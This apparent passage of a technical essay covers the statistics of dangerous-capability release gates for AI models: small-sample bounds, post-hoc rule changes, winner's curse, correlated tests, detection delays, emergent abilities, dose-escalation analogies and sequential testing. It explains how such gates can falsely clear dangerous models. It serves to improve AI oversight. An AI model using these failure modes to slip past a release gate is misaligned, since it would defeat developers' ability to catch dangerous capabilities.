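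These experiments used ordinary tasks and small models, and the loops changed only instructions, not the model's weights. The size of the effect may differ in safety training, but its direction should be the same, because a developer that keeps whichever patch produces the fewest dangerous successes is selecting partly on chance. Stricter rules for accepting a change also didn't reliably help. Over complete runs, none of the alternatives that Hu and Tang tried beat keeping whatever scored better.

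Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 items that nobody had used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. With no successes, 64 fresh independent trials would give an upper bound of 4.6%, just enough to pass a gate with a 5% threshold. The developer can use each set for only one decision, though. If the patched model fails and staff study the failures to write another patch, they need a new set. In Zhang, Wu and Qian's protocol, a repair after a failed test likewise counts as a new attempt and requires new data or a sequential design declared in advance.

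#### Changing the rule after the result

A single success in 20 trials often looks excusable, because the model may have guessed well or the task may have been easier than intended. A developer that planned to allow no successes may then decide to accept one. If it would always make that exception, a model that succeeds in 8% of trials passes the test 52% of the time, rather than the 19% expected under the original rule. The true error rate is that of the loosest rule the developer would have accepted, even if the written plan was stricter.

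The same applies to raising the danger threshold, dropping a task or redefining success after seeing the results. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes a strict remedy for software that modifies itself. Developers write each gate as code before they build the feature it protects, and rerun every earlier gate after each change, so the system can't set the standard it has to meet. This works well when a program can check the answer. Gates that depend on expert graders leave more room for reinterpretation, so the developer should also write down the grading rules and give them to someone outside the project before testing begins.

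### Why passing models look safer than they are

Even when a developer follows the plan exactly, the results of passed tests are biased. Consider the 8% model again, now with one success allowed in 20 trials. It passes with no successes 18.9% of the time and with one success 32.8% of the time, or 51.7% in all. The estimated success rate is 0% in the first case and 5% in the second, so the average estimate among passing runs is

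(0.189 × 0% + 0.328 × 5%) / 0.517 = 3.2%.

Averaged over all runs, the estimate matches the true rate of 8%. But the gate stops the runs with higher counts, which average 13.2%, so the estimates for released models average only 3.2%. Anyone who sees only those results will conclude that the model is well below the 5% threshold. If the gate allows no successes, the estimate for a passing model is always 0%, whatever its true rate.

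Publishing the upper bound as well as the estimate helps. After zero or one success in 20, the bound is 13.9% or 21.6%, both above the true 8%. But the 95% guarantee applies across all tests, including those that stop the model. A model with a true rate of 25% passes this test 2.4% of the time, and whenever it does, the published bound is too low. Among released models, the published bounds can therefore be too low more than 5% of the time, especially if many of the models that reach the gate are dangerous.

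Economists and geneticists call this problem the winner's curse. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize's value, and a gene that stands out in a large search usually has a smaller effect than it first seemed to. Several papers in 2026 found the same problem in AI benchmarks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that, among models with the same true performance, those near the top of a leaderboard tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones. Because the bias comes from sampling noise, a developer that keeps its test questions private to prevent leaks still gets the 3.2%.

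Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied adaptive benchmarking, in which developers use test questions to search for a better prompt or program and then report the winner's score. They tuned eleven openly available models on mathematics and law questions. Across four combinations of subject and search method, the winner's score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, partly because the reference mixes several good candidates instead of choosing one. The bias still affected decisions. In mathematics with random search, winner-based scores were correct about whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 comparisons. The proposed method, which repeatedly chooses candidates on one part of the data and scores them on another, was correct in 42.

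In a dangerous-capability test, the two kinds of selection have opposite effects. Staff who try many prompts and report the most successful one will tend to overstate the model's ability, which errs on the side of caution. If a gate releases only models with low counts, those counts will tend to understate the released models' ability.

Hu and Tang's model of acceptance decisions shows how much selecting only the changes that pass can bias their measured results. A change that truly worsens performance by one standard error of the measurement looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too favourable by 1.5 standard errors on average, so the harmful change appears to be a gain of about half a standard error.

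The simplest remedy is to run new trials after the decision and use only those to estimate the success rate. Twenty new trials on the 8% model will give 8% on average, though any one set will be imprecise. New trials matter most when the developer plans the next stage, because a trend projected from the original estimates for models that passed will start from a figure that is too low.

### Several capabilities at once

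A real gate covers several dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and sabotage of the developer's own research. If the gate opens only when the model passes the tests for all of them, it needs no correction for multiple testing, even if the tests aren't independent. Hait attributes this rule, the intersection–union principle, to work published in 1982.

Zhang, Wu and Qian show that correcting for multiple comparisons can weaken a gate that blocks a model update only when it detects harm. They simulated an update judged on 32 separate abilities, one of which had declined slightly more than the permitted amount. With a correction for 32 comparisons, the harm-detecting gate released the update in 99.7% of simulations, compared with 92.7% when it judged only one ability. A gate that required proof of acceptable performance on all 32 abilities released the update in 2.6% of simulations.

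Separate public claims need a correction for multiple testing. Suppose a developer tests a model for ten capabilities and announces each one that the tests suggest it lacks. If the model has all ten, independent tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false announcement. With the Bonferroni correction and a 5% threshold, each claim requires 104 clean trials instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's test, which compares the results in order of strength. It can be less strict, but it isn't valid for every pattern of dependence between tests.

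Developers describe each capability under its own heading in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. This can make a single gate decision look like several separate findings that a capability is absent.

Requiring a model to pass on every capability still increases false alarms. If a model's true success rate is 1% on each of ten capabilities, it has only a 0.3% chance of passing all ten tests when each has 59 trials and allows no successes. With 181 trials per capability and up to four successes allowed, the chance is 69%. Over three stages with such models, the chance of passing all 30 of these larger tests is 33%. A developer with many capabilities and many stages needs either very high power in each test or a less drastic response to a false alarm than stopping.

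#### Several tests of one capability

Developers often run more than one test for the same danger and must choose how many a model has to pass. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the consequences of this choice for a pool with 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. Each test passes 30% of unacceptable models and fails 5% of acceptable ones. The goal is for 99% of released models to be acceptable.

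If the tests make independent errors, requiring a model to pass 15 of 20 meets the goal and keeps nearly all the acceptable models. Requiring all 20 would keep only 36% of them. But tests of the same capability often miss the same flaws. Pollanen represents this as a correlation between the models' underlying scores on different tests. The following figures are for gates that require a model to pass every test.

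| Correlation between tests | Tests needed to meet the 99% goal | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Adding similar tests soon yields little extra assurance for the effort. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team with 500 checkpoints and 12 tests assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects to release 0.4 unacceptable models. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the expected number is 4.3. These figures come from a model with assumed error rates, but they are a good reason to measure how often tests fail together before adding more.

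Pollanen lets a model clear a gate by passing most of its tests only when those tests are noisy measures of the same requirement. A model that is safe in nine areas but dangerous in a tenth fails the gate.

OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was lenient because a model could avoid the High classification by falling short on any one of the three sets of cyber tests. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of reaching the warning level on each set, independently of the others, the rule would flag it only 73% of the time. Such a rule makes sense if each set measures an ability that an attacker needs. If the sets are imperfect measures of the same danger, one strong result should prompt further testing.

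### How late a developer may notice a crossed threshold

The calculations so far treat each capability as one success rate with one threshold. Developers often use a series of tests instead, ordered from mildly worrying tasks to extremely dangerous ones, and measure a model's danger by the hardest task it has completed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how this measure changes as AI systems improve.

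They place danger on a single scale, y, and write the current model's true level as yₜ. Tests can detect danger only up to that level. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how densely and effectively the tests cover each part of the scale. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects. The estimate is no higher than y only if every test between y and the true level misses, which gives

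P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to yₜ.

Since the tests can miss danger but don't produce false alarms, the estimate can be too low but not too high. The paper calls this bias positive, but it defines bias as the expected estimate minus the true level, which makes the bias negative. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level on average, so doubling the sensitivity halves the shortfall.

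The same formula gives the delay in noticing that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Once the true danger level is d units above the threshold, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is exp(−kd), where k is the sensitivity, assumed constant. A 95% chance of detection requires kd to be about 3, which is another form of the rule of three. A developer reaches that chance 1.5 units past the threshold if the sensitivity is 2, but only after 6 units if it is 0.5.

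In the paper's examples, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and has its threshold at 5. When the tests have a sensitivity of 2, the average delay is 0.5 steps. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the average delay rises to 1.5 steps, and the tests have an 8% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

When thin coverage above the threshold lowers sensitivity to 0.1 beyond level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 9% with the better tests and 41% with the weaker ones. But the average delay for the weaker tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that a test eventually detects. A developer that tracked only its past delays could think its monitoring had improved.

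A complete gap is worse, because if no tests cover the stretch of the scale that includes the threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing stays at zero until the AI model reaches the next group of tests. Meanwhile the true danger rises but the estimate doesn't change, which looks like a plateau in capability. The analysis also assumes that repeating an old test on a more capable AI model gives the same result, so a danger that the existing tests have missed stays hidden until somebody adds a new test, however many stages pass.

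Bova and colleagues use simulations to study how to allocate limited testing resources. Concentrating on tests just above the current estimate lets the bias grow, because each new set of tests starts from a figure that was already too low. If testing concentrates on the danger threshold instead, the developer gets little warning as models approach it. They recommend combining the two and starting early, since a late start requires more resources in less time for even a moderate chance of detection. Competition makes this advice difficult to follow because it leaves less time to build harder tests.

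The model is more useful for comparing testing plans than for estimating the danger of a real AI system. Its highest detected level is a lower bound, so it can show that a system is at least that dangerous but can't rule out greater danger. The paper leaves an upper-bound version to future work. Real dangers also don't fall neatly on one scale, since a system may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning an attack. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published evaluations by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but found it hard to infer test sensitivities from the reported results.

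The assumption that tests never give false positives is especially important. If a developer runs 100 independent tests above the model's true level, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, there is a 63% chance of at least one. The highest result would then overstate the danger, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate a model's ability. A developer that relies on the hardest completed task should therefore reproduce that success before treating it as the model's level.

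## How large a step a passed test permits

A passed test is evidence about the model tested, but developers often use the result to forecast what a more capable model will do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) distinguish this forecasting problem from evaluating an existing model, and quote Sam Altman, who called such predictions "a fun guessing game".

### From the present success rate to the next one

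A forecast needs a scale on which growth could plausibly be steady. Success rates can't rise steadily for long because they are capped at 100%, so statisticians usually work with the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's log-odds of success rise by 2 at every stage, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. If one model succeeds 1% of the time, the next three succeed 6.9%, 35.5% and 80% of the time. The 1% model would have no successes in a 20-trial test 82% of the time.

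That clean test leaves open a present success rate of up to 13.9%. If the log-odds rise by 2, the same result leaves open a rate of up to 54.4% for the next model. A developer that wants to keep the next model below a threshold p0 must therefore show that the present model's odds are below

[p0 / (1 − p0)] / eᵍ,

where g is the growth in log-odds from this model to the next. The table applies this to a 10% threshold.

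| Growth in log-odds (g) | Highest rate left open for the next model after 20 clean trials | Clean trials needed now to keep the next model below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 21.0% | 46 |
| 1 | 30.5% | 75 |
| 2 | 54.4% | 201 |
| 3 | 76.4% | 544 |

When the threshold is low, each extra unit of growth multiplies the required trials by about 2.7. The calculation also depends on an accurate value of g. If the developer expects growth of 2 and runs 201 clean trials, but growth turns out to be 3, the next model's rate could be as high as 23%.

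The 5% limit on false clearance in a series of stages holds for steps of any size, but it doesn't limit how dangerous the first dangerous model will be. With growth of 2, a model at 45% can follow one just below the 10% threshold. The next test will probably catch that model, but the developer will already have trained it.

### Whether capabilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave a reason to doubt that capabilities grow steadily with scale. It described tasks on which language models perform almost at random until they reach a critical scale, and then do far better. Nobody could have predicted these changes by studying smaller models. If dangerous capabilities behave this way, even a million clean trials on the current model are weak evidence about the next one.

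In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers score answers. They assume that a model's chance of getting one token (a word or piece of a word) right rises smoothly with its size. If an answer needs L correct tokens and the grader gives no partial credit, the chance of success is roughly the single-token chance raised to the power L.

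The same arithmetic can produce the series in the example above. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 63% of the time completes the task 1% of the time. At 77% per step, it completes the task 7% of the time, and at 90%, 35% of the time. Steady gains of 13 or 14 points in per-step accuracy therefore produce what looks like a sudden jump in the completion rate.

A small test exaggerates the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as one divided by the number of items, so a 20-trial test can't show a rate between zero and 5%. The most likely counts for the three models are zero, one and seven successes, so on a chart the ability would seem almost absent until the third stage.

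"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3 models doing arithmetic to test whether the choice of scoring method can make abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Performance improved smoothly with size when answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of as entirely right or wrong. Under the strict scoring but with more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

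This argument is only partly reassuring for a gate. An attacker needs a completed intrusion, so a jump from 7% to 35% in completed intrusions is a real increase in danger, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The developer may be able to see the jump coming, but only if it measures the underlying skill or runs enough trials to detect very low success rates.

#### Measuring very low success rates

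In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept strict scoring and increased the number of samples. They objected that changing the score doesn't explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer a question repeatedly until it has passed once or twice, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

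This method detected success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero. The estimate from any one question is rough. If a model first passes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K, but the 95% upper bound is about 3/K. Averaging over many questions makes the result more precise.

On several tasks, the rates followed a curve of the form

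success rate ≈ exp(−c N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and c and α are constants for the task. Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict a model with 2.4 billion. For one set of programming problems, a version that fitted each question separately predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. On a task about naming films from emojis, the same version predicted 0.31%, against an actual rate of 0.26%.

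These forecasts are impressive, but they cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, which is less than the fourfold interval Anthropic once used between tests.

Five of eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns improved faster than the curve allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. The other three lacked usable estimates for the smallest models, which never solved them in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that a chain of steps can't cause accelerated emergence if each step follows the curve, because the hardest step eventually slows the whole chain. They suggest instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem, and that the fastest-improving one eventually takes over. If so, a curve fitted to early progress would describe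 a slower method and underestimate the next model's ability.

They call their check of that explanation superficial, and they fitted the accelerating curves after the fact instead of predicting them. The practical obstacle for a gate is again the cost of expert grading.

#### The evidence since 2024

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that smoother scores don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and by the Brier score, a continuous measure of forecasting error. On both measures, performance still improved sharply once pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point.

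Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. When tested on adding longer numbers than they had trained on, models of the same size often split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the successful group.

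They found the same split when they reset the upper layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and retrained them on a mix of news text and exam questions, using 80 seeds. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous score. A 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned the exam format with every seed.

A series of passed tests may reflect luck in training as well as luck in testing. If each of five successive models had a 20% chance of acquiring a dangerous skill, all five would lack it 33% of the time. In that case, even unlimited testing of the five would correctly find nothing, but the sixth model could still have the skill.

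In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They looked for the first saved training checkpoint at which each model could do a simple task, such as continuing a repeated pattern. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the seed, though larger models learned earlier on average. Copying a few attention patterns (which control what parts of the text a model draws on) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one restored most of the ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training.

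*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The clearest evidence of jumps comes from tiny models and narrow skills. A network intrusion draws on many skills, which models may acquire at different times, so the separate jumps could partly average out unless the model already has every skill but one. A developer should therefore plan for ordinary growth while allowing for an occasional large jump.

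Google DeepMind's approach relies on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps when inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. This is easier to defend than assuming continuity in each separate skill, but a gate for hacking or biology has to account for jumps in those separate skills.

### Ways to allow for growth

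A developer can respond by changing the size of the step, its safety margin, or the evidence it uses to forecast the next model. Each option relies on an assumption about growth.

#### Smaller steps

Suppose a developer plans an expansion that will raise the log-odds by 2. Clearing the final model in a single step takes 201 clean trials at a 10% threshold. Two steps that each raise the log-odds by 1 take 75 trials each, or 150 altogether. Four steps take 184 and eight take 296, because every extra gate needs its own test. For low thresholds, the total is smallest when each step adds about 1 to the log-odds.

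However, if the final model's true rate would be 1%, using the pair of tests instead of the single test lowers the series' chance of passing from 76% to 68%. Each extra gate also takes staff time.

Smaller steps limit the growth in each step only if growth is gradual. If a skill arrives all at once, the whole jump falls within one step. Baherwani and colleagues saw jumps between checkpoints only 1,000 training steps apart. More frequent gates still help, because the developer discovers the jump sooner and has spent less time using the model without the right safeguards.

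#### A safety buffer

A developer can instead leave a buffer by stopping before the model reaches the danger threshold. To measure that buffer in effective compute, the developer needs to know how capability rises with compute. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 2 for every fourfold increase in effective compute. A sixfold increase then raises them by 2.6, so a developer that wants a sixfold buffer must stop once the success rate reaches 0.83%. Showing that a model is below that rate takes 360 trials without a success.

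The buffer also has to cover the interval between tests. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves only a factor of 1.5 for mistakes. A model just below 0.83% will reach 5.8% by the next test if its log-odds rise by 2, as expected. If they rise by 3, it will reach 14.4%, and the developer will discover that the model has already crossed the threshold. In this example, the buffer fails once growth is about 29% faster than assumed.

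Effective compute may also miss some of the growth. Barnett and Thiergart list changes in architecture, data quality and training methods among the things evaluators would have to track. A developer that changes its training method can't be sure the old exchange rate still applies.

Buffers measured in time are less reliable. Shah and colleagues expect progress to be roughly continuous in its inputs, but they set no limit on how fast it could happen in calendar time, because AI systems may automate AI research. If research becomes twice as fast, a capability that seemed six months away arrives in three. Google DeepMind's plan to prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold has the same weakness, unless staff update the forecasts as research speeds up.

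#### Partial credit

When a model completes no tasks, the developer can still record which steps it gets right. In the earlier ten-step task, 20 trials provide 200 step results if staff restart the model at each step, so that an early mistake doesn't end the attempt. If the model gets 126 of them right, the 95% upper bound on its success rate per step is 68.7%. Raising that to the tenth power gives an upper bound of 2.3% for the whole task, compared with 13.9% when only completed tasks are counted.

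This calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent. The estimate is too high, and therefore cautious, if some steps are harder than others, but it is too low if success on one step makes success on the others more likely. For example, a model that finds the right approach in 20% of its attempts and then does everything correctly will complete the task at least 20% of the time, even if its average step score implies a lower rate.

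One difficult step can also hide how quickly a model is becoming able to complete a task. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 1% of the time at the tenth completes the whole task 0.9% of the time. If its successor succeeds 90% of the time at the tenth step, the completion rate rises to 82%, while the average success rate per step rises only from 89% to 98%. Staff should therefore report each step separately and estimate how soon a model might overcome the weakest one. They should also consider whether an attacker could do that step by hand, because if so, the current model is already dangerous.

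#### Precursor tasks

Precursor tasks are easier tasks that a model should master before it can do the dangerous one, so successes on them are common enough to measure. Suppose a precursor is easier than the dangerous task by 3 units of log-odds, and the developer expects growth of 2 units by the next stage. The next model should then stay below 10% on the dangerous task if the present one is below 23% on the precursor. Showing this takes 12 precursor trials with no successes, compared with 201 such trials on the dangerous task itself.

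The saving depends entirely on the gap being 3 units. If it is only 1, a model with a 23% success rate on the precursor already succeeds at the dangerous task 10% of the time, and its successor will succeed 45% of the time.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify such a gap at present. A model might reach the dangerous capability by a route that doesn't need the precursor. Both capabilities might also depend on a third factor and appear together. Or a model might go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. A record of successful forecasts would help, but they warn that there may be too few model generations before the dangerous ones to build one.

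They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also argue that nobody can robustly justify the gap today, so their rule would halt that work now. Developers who reject this conclusion still need to explain why their own gap is large enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says that safety cases often rely on two premises, one of which is that precursors appear early.

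There is some evidence that easier tasks can help predict abilities that appear later. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that took this approach and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. A developer can test this approach on past models by counting the stages between success on an easier task and success on the harder one. If the gap has varied between one and four stages, the developer should plan for one or fewer.

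#### A model fitted across stages

Evidence from earlier models can also help if the developer allows for the failure rate rising from one model to the next. Suppose three successive models each complete 20 trials without a failure. Treating these as 60 trials of one model gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. But if the log-odds of failure rise by 2 with each model, the bound for the latest model is 12.1%, only slightly below the 13.9% from its own 20 trials.

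The developer also can't estimate the rate of growth from three clean tests, since zero successes at every stage are compatible with no growth and with very fast growth from a low level. An estimate requires some successes, which will often have to come from easier tasks.

Even then, the forecast is very uncertain. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 100 trials and the next, with four times the effective compute, succeeds in 9 of 100. The second model's true success rate is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. Extending the log-odds at a constant rate over another fourfold increase in compute gives a best estimate of 24% for a third model, with an upper bound of 59%. If growth is speeding up, as in the five tasks of Hu and colleagues, even 59% may be too low.

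### What dose-escalation trials can teach

Cancer researchers face a similar decision when they first give a new drug to people. They start with a low dose chosen from animal studies and raise it in stages to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. At each stage, they use results from a handful of patients to decide whether the next dose is safe enough to try.

Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, set out the traditional "3+3" rule. Doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, they move to the next dose. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of those has one. Otherwise they stop and take the dose below as the maximum. If the dose harms a share p of patients and q = 1 − p, the chance of moving up is

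q³ + 3pq⁵.

| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that severely harms half of patients therefore passes about one time in six, and the next patients receive a higher dose. The rule also leaves out most of the evidence, because each decision depends only on patients at the current dose. In simulations cited by Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher (2024) in *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials*, as few as 30% of trials using the rule identified the right dose. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* that about 74% of the trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used it, while about 10% used model-based designs.

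#### Using every dose and limiting overdoses

Model-based designs fit a curve to the results from all patients so far. The first of them, the continual reassessment method, dates from 1990. After each patient or group, researchers update the curve and choose the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to their target, without skipping any untested dose. In the version that Nizzardo and colleagues use,

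ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ₁ + e^θ₂ × ln(d/d_ref),

where d is the dose, d_ref is a reference dose, θ₁ sets the log-odds of harm at the reference dose, and θ₂ sets how quickly they rise. Because e^θ₂ is always positive, the estimated risk can only increase with the dose.

Under escalation with overdose control, a rule from 1998, researchers choose a dose whose calculated probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is within a fixed limit.

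An AI developer could use the same equation with effective compute in place of the dose. Suppose the danger threshold is 30% for the two models that succeeded in 3 and 9 of 100 trials. If the developer treats the uncertainty in the fitted line as a probability distribution, another fourfold increase in effective compute has a 37% chance of producing a model above the threshold. The developer can increase effective compute about threefold if it accepts a 25% chance, but only about 1.9-fold if it accepts a 5% chance. It can then use the gate to set the size of the next step as well as to decide whether to take it, and better evidence permits a larger step.

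AI developers would probably share doctors' reservations about these designs. Nizzardo and colleagues report that many clinicians see the designs as a black box and worry about losing the power to overrule them. Overdose control can also be so cautious that researchers settle on a dose too low to work. One alternative raises the dose when the weighted probability that the current dose is too low exceeds the weighted probability that it is too high. To use this rule for an AI gate, the developer would have to say how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one dangerous model.

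Nizzardo and colleagues also use milder side effects as a warning. Clinicians report those that suggest a higher dose would cause severe harm, and the model's estimate of severe risk rises with the number reported. In the study's simulations, this made researchers less likely to choose a toxic dose and no worse at finding the right one. These side effects serve the same purpose as precursor tasks, but clinicians have the advantage of seeing both kinds of harm in the same patients.

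#### Where the comparison fails

A higher dose is more of the same drug, so researchers can reasonably assume that toxicity rises with it. But the next AI model may have different training data, a different architecture or new tools, so it may lie on a different curve. A fitted curve is more trustworthy for checkpoints from one training run than for separate generations of models.

*A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* describes the usual sequence of doses, in which each increase is smaller than the last. AI developers tend to multiply compute at each generation, so the steps grow in absolute terms as the models approach dangerous capabilities. To copy the medical pattern, they would multiply compute by a smaller factor as the measured success rate rises.

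The two fields also tolerate very different risks. Cancer trials aim for a dose that causes severe side effects in roughly 20% to 30% of patients, because the patients are seriously ill and stronger doses may work better. Results from six patients give some information about a rate that high, but almost none about the rates of 1% or less that an AI threat model may require. An overdose also harms a patient who agreed to take part, whereas a dangerous model can harm many people who never agreed to the risk.

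Doctors can return to a lower dose after a bad result. An AI developer can shelve a model or withdraw access to it, but can't recall a stolen or published copy. The probability limit for an AI gate should therefore depend on what the developer could still undo.

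## Checking results as they arrive and after the gate

A developer can act on test results as they arrive, just as doctors in a dose-escalation trial decide what to do after every few patients. For instance, clearing a model early when its first trials go well saves time if an expert needs three hours to grade each transcript. But the error rates of a fixed-size test hold only if the developer chose the number of trials beforehand and reads the result once.

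### What unplanned looks cost

Suppose the danger threshold is a 5% success rate and the developer plans 59 trials with no successes allowed. The model succeeds once, so staff extend the test to 93 trials, a plan that would have allowed one success. If the model succeeds again, they extend it to 124, which would have allowed two. Each test is sound on its own, but together they give a dangerous model several chances to pass. The table shows what happens to a model exactly at the threshold.

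| Developer keeps looking until trial | Successes allowed at that look | Chance the model has been cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Checking after every trial is no worse than this, because a model whose bound is below 5% at trial 70 must have had no successes in its first 59 trials and would already have passed. The chance of a false pass rises when testers are willing to continue after a bad result, and it has no limit short of certainty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get the result they want, even when it is false. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of a treatment with no effect, in which researchers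 checked up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. A false effect appeared in 37.6% of the studies.

Checking results during a test does not raise the chance of false clearance if the checks can only stop a model. In the 181-trial test, staff can quit as soon as the fifth success arrives, because the model has already failed. They can also abandon the test sooner if it is going badly. The developer needs a special method only if it wants to pass models early.

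### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published such a method in the 1940s for quality control in factories. His sequential probability ratio test compares two success rates, here a dangerous 5% and an acceptable 1%. After each trial, staff update a score, the logarithm of how much more probable the results are at 1% than at 5%:

- a trial without a success adds ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041
- a success subtracts ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609.

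If the developer wants both error rates to be about 5%, the model passes when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and fails when it falls to −2.944. Testing continues while the score is between those limits.

A model that never succeeds passes after 72 trials. Each success adds about 39 to the number of unsuccessful trials needed to pass, so a model with one success passes at trial 112 and a model with two successes passes at trial 152. The test stops a model that succeeds twice within the first eight trials or three times within the first 48.

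For a model with a true rate of 1%, Wald's formula gives an average test length of 107 trials. A fuller calculation gives about 113 because it accounts for how a success can move the score well past the lower limit. The fixed plan with nearly the same error rates requires 181 trials.

| True success rate | Chance of passing, fixed 181 trials | Chance of passing, Wald's test | Average trials in Wald's test |
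|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 97% | 113 |
| 2% | 70% | 74% | about 160 |
| 5% (danger threshold) | 5% | 5% | about 80 |

The saving for the 1% model is therefore 38%, or 41% by Wald's formula. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly report that their sequential version of the test of p against p0 needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. At three hours per transcript, the saving in the example is about 200 hours of an expert's time.

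How many trials a sequential test saves depends on the fixed test it replaces. A model that can't do the task at all needs 72 trials to pass Wald's test, but only 59 to pass the zero-tolerance test. Models whose success rate falls between the two rates Wald's test compares take longest, because their results fit neither hypothesis well.

Some tests also run much longer than the average. Wald's test has no maximum length, so a developer with a limited budget has to set one and keep the gate shut if the model hasn't passed by then. This cap can't raise the rate of false clearance, but it does raise the rate of false alarms. With a cap of 181 trials, the 1% model passes 84% of the time, compared with 96% under the fixed plan. A developer that can't exceed 181 trials should therefore use the fixed plan unless it values the early finishes more than the extra passes.

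A sequential test is also slow when trials take a long time. Twenty agent tasks that each last a day take one day in parallel and twenty days one after another. If grading is the bottleneck, staff can run all the trials at once and grade the transcripts in random order until the test ends. The order has to be random because a test that starts with the hardest tasks will clear models too readily.

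A cleared model's results also need careful reporting. After 72 clean trials, the ordinary upper bound on the rate is 4.1%, but that figure assumes the test would have stopped at 72 trials regardless of the results. Wald's test supports only the claim it was designed for, that the rate is below 5%.

### Planned looks at batches

Group-sequential designs check the results a few times, rather than only once or after every trial. The developer schedules the checks in advance and makes each one stricter than a single check would need to be, so that the total chance of false clearance stays within 5%. Clinical trials use these designs to stop early when a treatment is clearly helpful or harmful.

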